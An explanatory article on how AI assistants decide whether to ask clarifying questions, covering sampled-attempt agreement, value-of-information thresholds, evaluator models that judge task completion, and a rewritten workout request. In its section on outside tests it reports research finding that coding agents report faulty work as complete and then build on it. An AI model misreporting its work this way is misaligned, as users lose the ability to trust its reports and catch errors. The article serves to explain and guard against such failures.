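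Even 59 matching attempts show only how the model usually interprets the request, and they may all share one wrong assumption. Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that this often happens when models write programs. One task was to return the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests showed that the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

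In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, such consistent misreadings occurred in about 3% of tasks in one standard collection and up to 32% in another, although researchers regard both as clearly worded. The rate rose above 50% in some cases when the tasks were deliberately made vague, contradictory or incomplete. Newer models may do better.

Clarifying questions may not help if the model bases them on differences between its own attempts. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that one round of such questions raised the rate of consistent misreadings to between 37 and 77% on the altered tasks. The questions can miss an assumption all the attempts share, and the answers then make the attempts more alike. The same paper points out that some choices have no right answer until a person makes them. Comparing attempts can't reveal a preference the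 user hasn't formed yet.

A model can also use its own attempts at a question to decide whether to ask for clarification, abstain or answer. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) showed models ten of their own answers to a question and had them choose among these options. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 40% to between 59 and 64%, depending on the prompt. It reached only 43% with a prompt that described the three options but didn't include the ten answers. Most of Qwen's gain came from abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, not from asking better clarifying questions. Models still had difficulty distinguishing answers that differed because the question was ambiguous from answers that differed because the model lacked the facts.

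Disagreement between attempts is therefore a good reason to ask a question, but agreement is a poor reason to stop asking.

### When a question isn't worth its cost

Each of these checks measures how well the model has understood the request. Another approach is to weigh the benefit of asking the next question against its drawbacks. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information, which is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now.

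Suppose a request has two readings, the model gives the more likely one a probability of p, and one question would settle which is meant. The question is then worth (1 − p) × L, where L is the loss from choosing the wrong reading. If asking itself causes a loss of c, the model should stop asking once p reaches 1 − c/L, because the question is then worth no more than c.

If the user needs one minute to answer a question and ten minutes to fix a wrong guess, then c = 1, L = 10 and the threshold is 90%. The popular 95% threshold would be right if the fix took twenty minutes. If the user could spot and fix the mistake in two minutes, the threshold would be 50%. With only two possible readings, the model should then never ask, because the more likely reading always has a probability of at least 50%.

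The answer may also be wrong or misleading. *CAPTURE* (2026) treats this as a fixed chance of error, which we can call e. If the model acts on the answer, the expected loss from asking rises to c + e × L, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/L − e. A 5% chance of error lowers the 90% threshold to 85%.

This approach differs from a plain confidence threshold because a model can be very unsure of something that makes no difference to what it should do. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a factory was blending sweets, and the prices of two ingredients had changed without the model knowing. Both changes reduced the best possible profit. But the best blend was the same at either price of glucose syrup, so the model had nothing to gain by asking about it. The new price of maltose did change the best blend, so it was worth asking about.

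*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this calculation before every question. The model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. For each question it could ask, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its decision. It asks the most valuable question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. The researchers tested the system with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task.

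The table shows Gemini's results on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much reward as a correct animal guess. The scores are rewards minus the penalty for asking questions.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Score of the best alternative | Score of the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
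| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for asking a question rose, so no single threshold would have suited every case. At the two highest penalties, the value-of-information rule did worse than not asking. That should never happen with perfect estimates, so the model's estimates of what its questions would achieve were probably too high.

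One alternative, which closely resembled the popular prompts, told the model to consider whether it was confident enough to act or should ask a question. This did better than strategies that ignored the particular case, but its results were inconsistent and worse than those of the more structured methods.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, REVOIR, on household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Part of the gain came from examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52%, about as many as a model that always asked, with one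 eleventh of the questions. This comparison is better evidence that the rule skips questions that aren't worth asking. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would have felt about the questions.

In a separate question-answering test, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then relied more on corrections and asked fewer questions, while the other methods asked more. Raising the effort setting of ordinary reasoning models did not replace such a rule, because the models generally asked for fewer clarifications and their answers didn't consistently improve.

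A question can also sound good without being useful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents. When they rewarded it for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable, the agents' success rate rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. When they rewarded it for question quality, as scored by another model, the success rate fell to 13.2%.

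These calculations all depend on the model's own list of readings and its own probabilities. If a reading is missing from the list, the calculation assigns no value to asking about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. In the ride-planning task, a 25-minute limit on rides made no difference to a planner who took every other record at face value, but it mattered once the planner knew the other hidden facts. A system that values questions one at a time could easily skip asking about the limit.

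### A separate judge or an outside test

A user can also have a separate model decide whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types /goal followed by a condition. Each time Claude finishes a turn, the software sends the condition and the conversation to a second, usually smaller model. According to Anthropic's documentation, this evaluator decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't yet met, Claude continues, guided by the evaluator's reason.

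The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can only judge what appears in the conversation. "All tests in test/auth pass" is a suitable condition because Claude runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. Anthropic recommends a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, and any constraints on how Claude reaches it. The user can add a limit, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

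"Until you fully understand the login code" would be a poor condition, because the evaluator would see Claude's summaries and perhaps a statement that it now understood, but couldn't compare either with the code. A better condition would require Claude to write down what ten login attempts will do, including some with expired passwords, before running them, and to get at least nine right. Both the predictions and the results would then be in the conversation for the evaluator to compare. Claude could still meet this condition through a lucky or narrow choice of attempts, so it helps if the user or another program chooses them.

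In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) warns against mistaking the evaluator for a reviewer, because it checks only whether the conversation meets the stated rules, not whether the work is good. Osmani has a second agent review the first one's work, and gives the example of an agent that accepts a page's speed after testing it only on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones. Osmani also advises against goals such as "keep going until this UI design is good", which don't specify a standard or who should apply it.

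An external test can't check for a requirement that its writer left out, but it is still much better than relying on the agent's report. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) warns that coding agents report faulty work as complete and then build on it, and advises users to try each result before making the next request. Being too strict does little harm. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it working, and rejecting one correct result in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points.

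### One request rewritten

Take the request "Design a workout routine for me. Ask me questions until you fully understand what I need." The user with the bad knee could write this instead:

> Write me a four-week training plan that I can do safely at home. It doesn't have to be the best possible plan. I had knee surgery six weeks ago, and I've attached my surgeon's list of forbidden exercises. First list the decisions that depend on something only I know. Ask me about the ones that would change the plan, in at most three rounds of five questions. Always ask if a wrong guess could hurt my knee. Don't ask about anything I could easily correct in a draft. Then send me a numbered summary of what the plan will include and leave out. Describe three situations we haven't discussed and predict what I'd want in each. Wait for me to approve or correct every item. When you write the plan, check each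 exercise against the surgeon's list and show me the result. At the top, list every assumption I haven't confirmed. If a wrong assumption could hurt my knee, leave out the exercises that depend on it.

The first paragraph replaces "fully" with a purpose, and the instruction contains no percentage. A serious knee injury might be a thousand times worse for the user than having to answer a question, so the model would need to be 99.9% confident to proceed without asking. No experiment suggests that a model's confidence is reliable at that level. It is safer to require the model to ask whenever the knee is at risk. The model should just guess when a mistake would do little harm and the user could fix it in a draft, such as scheduling squats on Tuesday instead of Wednesday.

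Pocock sets no limit on the number of questions because some plans need three and others fifty. A limit does less harm here because anything the model had no room to ask should appear in its list of assumptions, where the user can see it. The last sentence covers the case where the user doesn't read that list.

The model still selects the questions. To check whether it has missed any, the user could send the same request in two or three new conversations and compare the first rounds of questions before answering. If only one conversation includes a question about whether the user can kneel, the user can give that information in all of them. The user could also give the finished plan and the surgeon's list to a separate model, which would have no earlier answers to stay consistent with.

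Nobody has tested this wording, and a model might skip the summary or write the plan before the user has approved it. Those mistakes would be visible in the conversation, unlike a failure to understand. Checking the plan against the list would not catch an exercise that the surgeon forgot to forbid, so the user should also show the plan to the surgeon or a physiotherapist.
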